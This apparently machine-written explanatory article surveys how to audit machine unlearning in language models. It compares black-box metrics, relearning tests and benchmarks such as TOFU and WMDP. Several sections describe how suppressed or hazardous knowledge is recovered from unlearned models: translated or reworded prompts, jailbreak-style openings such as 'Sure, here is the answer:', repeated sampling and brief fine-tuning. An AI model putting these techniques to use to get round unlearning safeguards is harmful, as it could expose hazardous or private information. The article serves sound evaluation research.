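# Auditing machine unlearning: stress tests on model weights or black-box metrics

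## What is an unlearning audit, and what access does each test need?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained machine-learning model without training a new one from scratch. In an unlearning audit, someone inside or outside the company that built the model tests whether the material is really gone. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from very large collections of documents and memorise parts of them.

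Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Most of the early work responded to privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A person may invoke that right after a developer has already trained a model on their data, and deleting the record from a database doesn't change the model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) now lists copyright and safety alongside privacy as reasons for unlearning requests.

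An auditor can use black-box metrics or stress tests. A black-box metric is a score computed from the model's text outputs, or from the probabilities it assigns to words, without reading or changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A stress test alters the weights and measures whether the forgotten knowledge returns. One kind, the relearning test, trains the model briefly and measures how fast the knowledge returns. Another, the quantization test, stores the weights at lower numerical precision, often 4 bits per number, and then measures whether the knowledge has returned.

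### What counts as forgetting

The data or knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove is the forget set, and the data whose influence the model should keep is the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the classical definition. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R = D \ F the retain set. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so training on R yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact when the unlearned model follows that same distribution. Exactness is rarely attainable for large models, and most work accepts an approximation:

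Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is a model trained on R alone, L denotes the distribution of each, and τ is the tolerance. The distance can be measured on the models' weights or on their behaviour. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record can influence a result. It requires the probability of any outcome under either procedure to be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small constant δ.

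The retain model, Θ_R, can answer some questions about the forget set correctly because it generalises from related material, so an unlearned model should answer them too. In *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework for comparing methods and metrics, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) scored forgetting from 0 to 1 on a set of invented biographies, where a higher score means less remaining knowledge. The retain model scored 0.31. One aggressive method reached 0.97, but its privacy score, which measures resemblance to the retain model, was about 0.003 out of 1. Unusually poor performance on one person's data can reveal that the model was once trained on it.

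The sure way to get a model free of the forget set is to train again on the retain set. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. SISA, an older scheme, reduces the amount of retraining by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion request affects only one sub-model. It requires much more storage, and the developer has to adopt it before training starts, so it can't help with a model that was already trained without it.

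### Methods and benchmarks

Ordinary training makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this for the forget set, making that text less probable, but it often damages unrelated abilities. A common variant, GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

Preference-based methods adapt techniques that train a model to favour some answers over others. The best known is negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to disfavour the forget-set answers. As the probability of an answer falls below its level in the original model, NPO pushes it down less strongly, which slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.

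Representation methods act on activations, the intermediate values a model computes between input and output. RMU, the standard example, changes the weights so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random vector and text from the retain set produces nearly the same activations as before.

Filters and system prompts do not change the model's weights. A filter blocks certain questions or answers, and a system prompt adds standing instructions before every conversation. These controls suit operators who cannot change the weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-context method that needs only query access, whereas NPO and RMU both need access to the weights.

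Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on these profiles (train an existing model further on a small dataset), then try to remove some of them. Dorna and colleagues try to remove a tenth, or 400 pairs. Because the authors do not exist, the model has no other source for the facts, and producing a retain model takes only one more round of fine-tuning. MUSE does something similar with news articles and books. Its measures include verbatim reproduction, knowledge of the content and privacy leakage.

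WMDP instead tests existing models, using 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Researchers did not inject this knowledge, so training a retain model would take a lot of compute, and unlearning is judged successful if accuracy falls. Xu and colleagues add that WMDP measures how well a model answers questions about hazards, which is not the same as measuring harmful action.

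### Removal and suppression

Knowledge is removed when it is no longer in the weights, and suppressed when it is still there but does not show in ordinary outputs. Suppose a developer has to make a model forget one of TOFU's invented novelists, and installs a filter that blocks every question containing her name. Users get refusals, so the unlearning looks successful on any score based on the answers they receive. But the weights have not changed, and anyone who runs the model without the filter can ask for her birthplace and get it.

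Suppression is harder to detect when it is built into the weights. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood, and RMU as obfuscation, because neither approach guarantees a match with the retain model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise places most gradient-based methods at the level of behavioural suppression, which holds against an adversary who can only send ordinary prompts. At the next level up, the internal traces are weaker but partly recoverable. The paper treats true forgetting, which would hold even against someone with the weights, as an open problem.

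*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists cases in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten material by training the model on harmless data, on similar facts or on the retain set. In one case, a single fine-tuning step was enough. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a method has removed knowledge just because it edits the weights.

### Three purposes of an audit

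How much this matters depends on why someone asked for unlearning. A privacy deletion targets a particular set of records. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this "untraining", which aims to undo the effect of training on those records. The model may keep whatever it would have learned from other data. A natural audit checks whether an outsider can still tell that the records were in the training data, which membership inference tries to guess from the model's outputs.

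When the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, the forget set is only a sample of the subject, and unlearning has to remove knowledge beyond that sample. Removing three of a thousand virology papers would satisfy the privacy definition but leave the model's knowledge of virology almost intact. Triantafillou and colleagues define the proper reference here as a model that never trained on any example of the subject, but concede that listing every example may be impossible in practice. An auditor who checks only for the documents in the forget set can pass a model that still has the hazardous knowledge.

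Copyright falls between the two. A publisher may object to the model reproducing passages word for word, or may want everything the work contributed to the model removed, which is much harder to test. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on a dataset of worked mathematical reasoning. After unlearning, it fails on the questions from that dataset but still solves a wide range of hard problems. Whether it has forgotten the dataset depends on whether the retain model could solve those problems as well, which can't be determined by testing only the original questions.

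*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. This applies equally to auditors and developers. A reliable filter might satisfy a publisher who objects to verbatim copying, but not a request to remove someone's data from the model, and it gives no protection against hazardous use once the weights are public.

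### What each level of access permits

Tests differ in what they require of the auditor's connection to the model. Four levels cover the cases that matter for unlearning.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read the answers | Overlap between answers and the true text; quiz questions; rephrased or adversarial prompts |
| Token probabilities | Also read how probable the model finds each token (a word or piece of a word) | Probability of the true answer; comparison of true and false answers; most membership inference |
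| Fine-tuning access | Train a hosted model further through an interface, without seeing its weights | Relearning tests, within the limits the host sets |
| Weight access | Run, read and alter the parameters, on the auditor's machines or the developer's | All of the above, quantization tests and inspection of activations |

Papers on auditing classify access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts both token probabilities and fine-tuning under "grey-box" access, between querying a system and full access to its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and source code. For unlearning, fine-tuning is better treated as a separate level, because it lets an auditor run a stress test without receiving the weights.

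Black-box metrics differ in the access they need. Dorna and colleagues compare twelve metrics, none of which changes the weights. Judging by their definitions, seven need token probabilities. Four are forms of membership inference, two measure the probability of the correct answer, one in its original wording and the other in a paraphrase, and the last is the truth ratio, which compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar but false one.

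Two more tests need control over how the model's answer begins. Extraction strength is the share of the true answer that remains after the shortest opening from which the model can complete the rest correctly. If the true answer is 20 tokens long and the model needs the first five to finish it, the score is 0.75. To find this opening, the auditor has to place the first words of the true answer in the model's own reply and let it continue. Exact memorization supplies the true answer up to each position and checks whether the model's top choice is the next token.

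The remaining three metrics are based on the overlap between the model's text and the true answer. One of them uses the phrase "Sure, here is the answer:" to elicit suppressed content. If the phrase has to open the model's reply, this metric too requires the auditor to control how the reply begins. An auditor with an ordinary chat window can therefore run only two or three of the twelve metrics.

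Hosted services do not reliably provide the rest of this access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents a prefill feature that lets a customer write the start of the model's answer, and notes that requests using it return an error on models that don't support it. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software vendor Agno, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill. Without it, an auditor cannot measure extraction strength in its standard form.

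Token probabilities are also only sometimes available. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its programming interface, says that the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A post on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models. Another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports getting them from those two models with reasoning switched off. These are customers' accounts of particular models, and support may have changed since. Even when the service returns probabilities, they may cover only the text the model generated, whereas most of the metrics above need the probability of an answer the auditor specifies.

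### What an auditor needs besides the model

Most tests require access to the unlearned model, and the auditor also needs the forget set, or at least a precise description of it, to know what to ask about. Sharing the set or its description is a risk when the unlearning involves a privacy request or a hazardous subject.

Access to the original model matters because a wrong answer from the unlearned model proves little if the original never had the fact. Xu and colleagues use the original to establish that the target was present. They also warn that someone who compares the two models may be able to work out what the developer removed.

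A retain model is the most useful of the three and the hardest to get. It provides a baseline for membership inference, which compares the forget set with similar texts that the model was not trained on. If the model retains no trace of the forget set, the test should separate the two no better than chance. But real comparison texts are never perfectly matched, so some separation appears even in a model that never trained on the forget set. MUSE corrects for this by running the same test on a retain model. Dorna and colleagues concede that the need for matched texts or a retain model limits the practical use of privacy metrics, so they did not tune unlearning methods on those metrics. Relearning tests also need a retain model, because any model learns something from fresh training, and only the retain model shows how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it.

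These tests don't cover the product around the model. A chatbot that looks up documents or saves past conversations can still retrieve the forgotten fact from them, and Xu and colleagues argue that evidence about the model alone cannot show that the fact is gone from the whole system.

### The dispute

Stress tests seem better than black-box metrics at detecting suppression because they reveal knowledge that ordinary questioning misses. Yoon and colleagues cite cases where light fine-tuning or quantization recovered answers as proof that a model's failure to produce an answer does not show that the knowledge is gone. But stress tests require altering the weights, which takes computation beyond the measurement itself.

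Developers can run black-box metrics after every change to a model because they take little compute, and outsiders can run at least some of them. Dorna and colleagues partly favor these metrics. They would keep stress tests for final audits before deployment, partly because an auditor may not have the weights, and they hope for metrics good enough to use without stress tests. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how often a black-box metric passes a model that a stress test would fail, and on whether knowledge that returns under a stress test was still in the model before the test.

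## How do black-box metrics work, and how well do they detect remaining knowledge?

Black-box metrics can replace stress tests only if they separate models that have the target knowledge from models that never had it. Dorna and colleagues measured this property, called faithfulness, for all twelve metrics they compared. The results vary widely, partly because the metrics compute different things.

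### Scores based on the true answer

Eight of the twelve metrics start from a question x in the forget set and its true answer y. Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, y_k is the k-th token, and y_<k is the sequence of tokens before it.

Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that are the model's top choice at their position:

EM = (1/|y|) × Σ_k 1[the top choice given x and y_<k is y_k]

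The bracketed term is 1 when the tokens match and 0 when they don't. A mistake lowers the score only slightly, because the auditor supplies the correct token before the model moves on to the next position.

Extraction strength is stricter:

ES = 1 − k*/|y|

Here k* is the smallest number of opening tokens the model must be given to write the rest correctly. If the model can complete a ten-token answer only when given the first three tokens, k* is 3 and extraction strength is 0.7. An error near the end lowers extraction strength much more than exact memorization. If the model gets every token of the ten right except the ninth, exact memorization is 0.9, but extraction strength is only 0.1, because the auditor has to supply nine tokens before the model completes the answer correctly.

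In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024), Wang, Han and colleagues compared five candidate metrics and recommended extraction strength, mainly because its scores held up best when they attacked the models. They also wanted a metric that works across tasks without hand-written prompts or a retrained reference model.

Answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

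p(y | x) = Π_k p(y_k | x, y_<k)

Long answers get low scores even when the model gives each token a high probability. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, so comparisons need answers of similar length or a correction for length. Paraphrased probability applies the same formula to a reworded version of the true answer, which reduces the effect of memorising one particular sentence on the score.

The truth ratio compares a reworded true answer, y_para, with a false answer of similar form, y_pert:

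TR = p(y_para | x) / (p(y_para | x) + p(y_pert | x))

If the true sentence has probability 0.03 and the false one 0.01, the truth ratio is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. If unlearning makes both sentences ten times less probable, the ratio stays at 0.75, but answer probability falls to a tenth. Published truth ratios are not all comparable, because TOFU originally used a version designed to show resemblance to the retain model, and Dorna and colleagues changed it so that a higher value means more knowledge.

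ROUGE needs only the text of the model's answer, which it compares with the true answer. Researchers developed it to grade automatic summaries, and the common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose the true answer is "The author was born in Kuwait City" and the model writes "The author was born in Lima". Five of the seven true words appear in order, so word recall is 5/7, or 0.71, although the fact is wrong. A model that replies only "Kuwait City" reveals the fact but scores 2/7, or 0.29. ROUGE can therefore overstate or understate remaining knowledge when answers are full sentences and the fact being tested is only a word or two.

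### Membership inference

The other four metrics are forms of membership inference. They score whole texts and measure how well the scores separate the forget set from texts the model never saw.

The versions differ in the score they use. LOSS is the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens, which tends to be lower for texts the model trained on. ZLib divides LOSS by the text's size after ordinary file compression, since repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Min-K averages over only the least probable tokens in the text. Min-K++ does the same after adjusting each token's probability for the spread of probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so it also needs the probabilities of tokens that aren't in the text.

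The result is an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set text gets a more familiar-looking score than a randomly chosen unseen text. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. To correct for imperfectly matched texts, some researchers rescale the result against a retain model. One such formula is

s = 1 − min(|AUC_unlearned − AUC_retain| / AUC_retain, 1)

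If the retain model has an AUC of 0.50 and the unlearned model 0.65, s is 0.7. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.20 scores lower, at 0.4, because the forget-set texts look unnaturally unfamiliar to it.

### Sixty models with known histories

To measure faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues needed to know which models had learned the facts being tested. They trained 60 copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on versions of TOFU. Thirty learned the facts in the forget set and thirty did not.

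The training data varied so that a metric could not succeed merely by recognising a style of text. Among the models with the knowledge, ten trained on the original questions and answers, ten on paraphrased answers, and ten on Wikipedia-style biographies containing the same facts. Among the models without it, ten trained on the retain set alone, ten also trained on the forget-set questions with incorrect answers, and ten trained on biographies of real celebrities. Each set of ten combined five learning rates with two stopping points, after five and ten passes through the data.

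Faithfulness is also an AUC, but over models instead of texts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated the test with the same design and model size.

| Metric | Access needed | AUC, Dorna and colleagues | AUC, Lee and colleagues |
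|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | Probabilities of chosen answers | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | Probabilities of supplied texts | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | Probabilities of supplied texts | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | Probabilities of supplied texts | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Extraction strength | Control of how the reply begins | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Exact memorization | Control of how the reply begins | 0.90 | 0.82 |
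| Paraphrased ROUGE | Text only | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | Text; perhaps control of how the reply begins | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Answer probability | Probabilities of chosen answers | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | Probabilities across the vocabulary | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE | Text only | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probabilities of chosen answers | 0.71 | 0.71 |

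The bottom of the table probably reflects the problem with Lima and Kuwait City. A model trained on the right questions with the wrong answers has learned how TOFU answers are phrased. It can reproduce most of the words in a true answer, and assign high probability to the words around the fact, without having learned the fact itself. The truth ratio largely cancels this advantage because it compares true and false sentences that share their phrasing and differ in the fact.

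The best result in the table for an auditor with text-only access is 0.89, though Lee and colleagues report 0.83 for the same metric. Every metric in the table that scores above 0.89 requires token probabilities or control over the start of the reply.

Metrics that read the model's internals do not always outperform black-box metrics. Lee and colleagues also tested four metrics that need access to the weights but do not change them. One compares the unlearned model's activations with the retain model's, and scored 0.65. Another measures how sensitive the parameters are to the forget set, and scored 0.71. Both did worse than ROUGE in the same test. A third, which decodes intermediate activations into words, scored 0.93.

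The paper's own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score, had the highest faithfulness, at 0.97. It copies the unlearned model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and measures how far the probability of the true answer drops. If the drop is as large as when the activations come from a retain model, that layer counts as erased. This tests more directly whether the knowledge is still there, but its faithfulness is only about 0.02 higher than the truth ratio's.

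### What an AUC of 0.79 means for a single verdict

With 30 models in each group, there are 900 possible pairs of one model with the knowledge and one without. An AUC of 0.79 means that ROUGE ranks about 711 of these pairs correctly and 189 incorrectly, counting each tie as half correct.

An auditor, though, has a single model rather than a pair, and must choose a cut-off score below which it passes. The AUC does not give the error rate at any particular cut-off, but it allows a rough estimate if we assume that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. With ROUGE, which has an AUC of 0.79, the best cut-off would then pass about 28% of models that still had the knowledge and fail about 28% of clean ones. With the truth ratio, which has an AUC of 0.95, both error rates would be about 12%.

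Choosing the cut-off is also difficult. Dorna and colleagues knew which of their models had the knowledge, so they could pick the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy. An auditor of a deployed model has no such set of models to calibrate on, and a cut-off based on data about invented authors may not suit virology or a newspaper archive.

The exact ranking is also uncertain. By a standard approximation, the sampling error with two groups of 30 is about 0.06 for an AUC of 0.79 and 0.03 for an AUC of 0.95. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since many of the models share training data. The truth ratio's lead over ROUGE is convincing, but its lead over extraction strength and the Unlearning Depth Score's lead over the truth ratio are not.

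Results may also change with the kind of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) similarly compared 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text. BLEU, another word-overlap score, ranked first on a combined measure of faithfulness and robustness, and ROUGE-L ranked second.

The most important limit is that none of the 60 models had gone through unlearning. The test therefore measures how well a metric distinguishes models that learned the facts from models that never saw them. It gives little evidence about how well the metric detects knowledge when an unlearning method has suppressed the answers it checks. Dorna and colleagues examined that separately by stress-testing unlearned models.

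### Asking the question differently

An easy way to look for suppressed knowledge is to change the prompt. Doshi and Stickland (2024) did this early on in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* with two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. They applied RMU and LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, to biology articles from Wikipedia and to the biology and cybersecurity texts that accompany the WMDP questions. In each case they tuned the method until accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell below 20%, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

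They then rewrote the questions as poems, replaced technical terms with common words, translated the questions, or put filler text before them. They also tried placing five solved questions from an unrelated subject before the real one. Translation and the solved questions raised accuracy the most. On the biology questions, Llama's accuracy after LLMU rose from 0.117 to 0.396 when five solved college chemistry questions came first, compared with 0.696 before unlearning. Zephyr's accuracy after RMU rose from 0.097 to 0.298 when the questions were in Telugu. For Zephyr after LLMU, no rewording improved accuracy on the cybersecurity questions.

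The largest gain they report is 1,750%, for Llama after LLMU on cybersecurity questions in Farsi. Accuracy rose from 0.010 to 0.178, which is still below chance and well short of the original model's 0.466. But Doshi and Stickland also recorded accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Before translation, that accuracy was 0.514, which implies that the model answered only about 2% of the questions. In Farsi it answered about 38% of them and got 0.468 of those right, almost exactly the original model's accuracy. Unlearning had mainly stopped the model from answering, so an auditor who looked only at overall accuracy might have found both scores reassuring.

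These figures are the best results from a range of rewordings. Some prompts will do better by luck, so the figures somewhat exaggerate the effect. Doshi and Stickland ran a statistical test to confirm that the answers were not random.

Jailbreak-style openings are also meant to get past a refusal. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, such an opening improved only slightly on plain ROUGE, from 0.79 to 0.83, and Lee and colleagues found a similar gain. Paraphrased ROUGE improved more in both tests. Wang and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts generally changed metric scores less than retraining did. An opening phrase takes almost no effort to add, but it is a weak substitute for varied questions.

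### Drawing many answers

Most benchmarks judge a single answer produced by greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. Deployed chatbots usually sample instead, so less probable tokens sometimes appear. If a name the model was supposed to forget has become the second most probable token, greedy decoding will never output it, but a user who asks often enough will see it.

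Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn made an early attempt to measure this in 2024. As Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, describe it, they drew many answers but averaged the leakage over them. An average hides the risk from someone who keeps asking. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore score the worst answer out of k:

leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)]

Each S is the score of one sampled answer, from 0 to 1, on the auditor's chosen metric, and E is the expected value. To see why k matters, suppose one answer in 50 contains the fact. A single sample leaks it 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one leak in 128 samples is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%.

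They drew 200 answers per question on TOFU and used a model trained for the task to check whether each answer implied the true one. The table gives some of their results with unrestricted sampling. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE-GradDiff is their own method, which repeatedly adds the model's leaking answers to the forget set.

| Model | Leakage in 1 answer | Worst of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
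| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| After BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| After RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the results for the retain model complicate this. That model was never trained on the invented authors, yet in 128 attempts it produced a matching answer for about 62% of the questions, presumably through lucky guesses and scoring errors. Most of NPO's 0.745 therefore can't count as evidence of remaining knowledge. The gap between NPO and the retain model does count, and it grew from 0.04 with one answer to 0.12 with 128, so repeated sampling did expose more knowledge, though much less than one would infer from the raw score.

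One example from MUSE shows how a false alarm can arise. The correct answer to a question about the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666, is 669. The retain model, which had not trained on the article, gave 669 in at least one of its 64 answers. Without the retain model as a control, an auditor would have recorded 669 as a leak.

By the same control, a score can also be too low. RULE-GradDiff scores 0.041, far below what a model with no knowledge of the authors would get, so it has overshot if unlearning is defined as resembling the retain model.

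Sampling settings also affect the result. Temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, and top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. On TOFU, raising the temperature while keeping top-p at 0.2 left leakage nearly constant because top-p still excluded the sensitive tokens. Raising top-p to 1 increased leakage even at a low temperature. An auditor with text-only access can sample the model repeatedly, but if the host fixes top-p at a low value, the samples will reveal little about what the same model would output on a host with a higher top-p.

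### Judging what an answer means

Drawing more samples doesn't help if the metric scores them incorrectly. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) describes cases of "spurious unlearning", in which the standard metrics fell although the answer still revealed the supposedly unlearned fact.

In their main example, the question is which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, usually writes her books in. The original model replied that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." Yet all three metrics indicated successful unlearning: answer probability had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE from 1.00 to 0.20, and the truth ratio, in a version where lower means more forgetting, from 0.63 to 0.34. A different version of the truth ratio had the highest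 faithfulness among the twelve metrics, so even this metric can mislead once a method has targeted the answers it checks.

Low scores can also come from a broken model. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of another author's parents by repeating the word "always", and all three metrics were close to zero.

Li and colleagues explain the rewording by what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so lowering the probability of the exact answer raises that of others. The increase tends to go to answers that were already probable, many of which reword the same fact. In their experiments, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of such answers. The effect persisted under NPO, but it faded under gradient ascent because that method later damaged the model so badly.

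"English" is an easy guess, so that example alone is weak evidence of what the model still knows. The comparison with a retain model is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the answers were to the original ones, and it rated NPO's answers considerably closer than the retain model's.

A language model acting as judge is given the question, the true answer and the tested model's reply, and judges whether the reply reveals the fact. Li and colleagues used two ratings from 0 to 5, one for how natural the text is and one for how far its content differs from the original answer. Together, the ratings distinguish the "always" failure from the "English" failure, which a single overlap score cannot do. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a yes-or-no judgement and found that it agreed closely with their automatic check for whether an answer implies the truth.

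A judge isn't always necessary. For MUSE's news articles, where answers are short keywords, Reisizadeh and colleagues preferred ROUGE recall because it gives partial credit and the answers contain little template wording for it to reward. They found a judge more useful on WMDP, since a model can pick the wrong option and still reveal hazardous information in its explanation. After NPO, the model scored 26% on the biology questions, about chance. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it in over 90% of cases, and without any options it produced gibberish. After RMU, by contrast, the judge found clear leakage in free-form answers once sampling was unrestricted.

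Judge models also make mistakes, and a score can depend on which model is used and how the auditor words its instructions. Using a judge through a commercial service means sending the forget set to another company, which may be unacceptable when handling a privacy request.

### A lower bound on what the model can reveal

All these tests try a limited number of prompts, samples and wordings. A correct answer that a retain model would not have given shows that the knowledge is still accessible, but a wrong answer shows only that this attempt did not elicit it. The highest leakage an auditor finds is therefore a lower bound on what the model can reveal, and a better prompt may raise it.

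Token probabilities also have this limitation. They can detect a fact that the model never writes in a greedy answer, but they cover only the wordings the auditor supplied, and the squeezing effect moves probability to others that the auditor may not have thought of.

The bound also depends on removing points scored without the knowledge, such as those for the five matching words in the Lima answer or the guess at bus route 669. Adding more prompts and samples brings the bound closer to the true amount of remaining knowledge but also produces more chance matches, so the auditor has to run the same tests on a retain model. If there is no retain model, similar questions about facts that cannot have been in the model's training data give a rougher baseline.

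Doshi and Stickland's results show how loose the bound can be. After unlearning with LLMU, Llama answered 11.7% of the biology questions correctly when they asked directly, and 39.6% with their best prompt. After they briefly trained it on general web text, it reached 71.3%, slightly above its accuracy before unlearning.

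## What does a relearning test show, and when does recovered knowledge prove failure?

A relearning test can recover knowledge that prompting does not, as Doshi and Stickland found when they briefly trained an unlearned model on web text. But a higher score after training is evidence that unlearning failed only if the training could not have taught the model the answers. Judging that depends on the training text and on what the auditor compares the result with.

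### The steps

The auditor first scores the unlearned model on questions about the forget set, usually with a black-box metric such as extraction strength, and then picks the text to train on. It can be the whole forget set, part of it, related text such as public articles on the same subject, or unrelated text, often the retain set. The less this text reveals about the answers, the more strongly their return suggests that the model had kept the knowledge. But text too remote from the forget set may fail to bring back knowledge the model still has.

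The training is short. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used one epoch (a single pass through the training text) as their standard, or about 50 weight updates for their smallest training set. The auditor then tests the model again, preferably on questions whose answers were not in the training text. If the training and test questions are the same, a high score may only mean that the model memorised the answers during this training.

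Finally, the auditor puts a retain model through the same training and asks it the same questions.

### Why the test needs a retain model

If a relearning test trains on the forget set itself, even a model that never had the knowledge will learn some of it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues trained a retain model for ten epochs on TOFU's forget and retain sets together, and its extraction strength rose from 0.060 to 0.365. Without that control, an auditor could mistake the same rise in an unlearned model for recovered knowledge.

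Dorna and colleagues therefore compare the two models' gains:

r = (gain of the retain model) / (gain of the unlearned model)

The ratio r is the retain model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, capped at 1. Each gain is the score after training minus the score before. If the retain model gains 0.20 and the unlearned model gains 0.50, r is 0.4. The unlearned model gained two and a half times as much from the same text, which suggests that some knowledge had remained. If both gain 0.20, r is 1, and the test gives no sign of remaining knowledge.

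Dorna and colleagues use this recovery ratio to judge metrics rather than single models. They trained about 400 unlearned models on the forget set, leaving out those that had lost more than 20% of their general ability and those that did not already count as unlearned under the metric being judged. The recovery ratio was 0.43 when measured with truth ratio, 0.48 with ROUGE and 0.68 with extraction strength, but 0.98 with paraphrased probability, which had the lowest faithfulness of the twelve metrics. An auditor who measured relearning with paraphrased probability alone would have seen almost no difference between unlearned models and the retain model.

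The ratio also depends on where each model starts. Suppose relearning raises an unlearned model's score from 0.05 to 0.30 and the retain model's from 0.20 to 0.35. The ratio is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, which looks like a partial failure, yet the unlearned model still scores lower than the retain model. It gained more because unlearning had pushed its starting score below that of the retain model, which lacks the knowledge. When both gains are tiny, say 0.01 and 0.02, the ratio is 0.5 but may be only noise.

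A criterion from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), avoids both problems by comparing final scores:

Acc(T(Θ′)) ≤ Acc(T(Θ_R))

T is the relearning procedure, and Acc is accuracy on the part of the forget set that T did not use. After identical training, the unlearned model should do no better than the retain model. The model that went from 0.05 to 0.30 meets this criterion. But final scores alone do not show how fast a model relearned, so an auditor does best to report both models' scores before and after relearning.

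Siddiqui and colleagues applied the criterion to image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. In one experiment, the forget set consisted of unusual examples that made up a tenth of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50% of these pictures, as did a model retrained without them. The researchers then trained all the models further on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

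This is about as clear as a relearning result can be, because the training pictures contained no forget-set examples and the control did not change. The knowledge must therefore have been in the weights already. The choice of unusual pictures mattered because unlearned and retrained models behaved alike on typical airplanes, which a classifier can recognise without having trained on those particular pictures.

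Siddiqui and colleagues chose images because they consider results from language models harder to interpret. It is often unclear which training texts gave a model a piece of knowledge, scores vary with the wording of a question, and a model may infer a fact that appears in no training document. A fact that returns after relearning could therefore be one that the retain model would also have inferred.

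### Training on text that cannot teach the answers

Retain models are rarely available for large language models, so researchers have tried to reduce the need for that control by choosing training text that does not contain the answers. If the text has too little information to teach a model the answers, any correct answer after training must come from another source.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning. They criticise earlier work, including a study that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books even though those books directly answer some of the test questions.

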